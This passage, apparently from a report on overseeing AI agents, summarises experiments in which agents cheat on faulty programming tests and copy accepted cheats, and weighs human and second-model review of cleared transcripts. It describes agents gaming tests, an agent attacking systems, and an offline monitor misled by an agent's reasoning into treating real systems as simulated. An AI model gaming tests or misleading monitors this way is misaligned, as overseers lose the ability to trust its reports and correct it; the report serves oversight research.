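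Warnings also reduced cheating. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent about the faulty test reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. A warning was much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated in that case.

Reviewers can also use copying to find cheats the monitor missed. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Once reviewers have confirmed one cheat, the cleared transcripts of agents that saw it are a good place to look for others. At this rate, checking six of them would find two or three cheats.

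Reviewers should also check what the same agents did next. In one experiment, agents continued to a second problem in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes. In the large networks, no agents cheated on the second problem.

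It is unclear how often cheating spreads this way in real work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### Privacy and automated re-reading

Developers have a reason not to let people read cleared transcripts. Agents' transcripts contain whatever employees typed and any files the agents opened. OpenAI argues that showing people only the interactions that look problematic limits how much of this material they read.

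Reading a random sample would be a real intrusion on privacy and might reveal little. Suppose OpenAI's staff had read 200 random cleared transcripts a week during the five months. They would have read about 4,400, more than four times the number of moderate alerts, although each transcript would have had only about a 1 in 4,500 chance of being read. If they had found no misses, there could still have been up to about 13,600 among 20 million transcripts, so the sample would have ruled out only a failure in which misses outnumbered moderate alerts by more than about 14 to 1.

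Employees could reasonably object to that trade, but removing names and passwords before review would reduce the loss of privacy. The objection is much weaker for training and test transcripts, which usually contain no employee's private messages, so developers could sample those far more heavily.

For everyday use, a second AI model can re-read the cleared transcripts and send people only the ones it disputes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had a model check every human-written message in contractor traffic that no monitor had logged. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. At 50 a week, people could read all 1,197 in about six months.

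After finding the fourth security incident, Anthropic also ran the search of 481 million transcripts described earlier. Claude read only the transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is decent evidence that the company has not overlooked another incident of the same kind, but it provides little evidence about harm that leaves no trace of internet access. Finding the known incidents was also an easy test, because Anthropic designed the search with them in mind.

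A second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. Anthropic tested whether its new offline monitors, which read an agent's reasoning, would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. They would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems Mythos 5 was attacking as simulated. A second monitor of the same kind could easily have made the same mistake on that transcript.

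The problem may be getting worse. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A developer that relies on a second model to re-read transcripts should therefore give that model independent evidence, such as network logs, and withhold the agent's own explanation on at least some passes.
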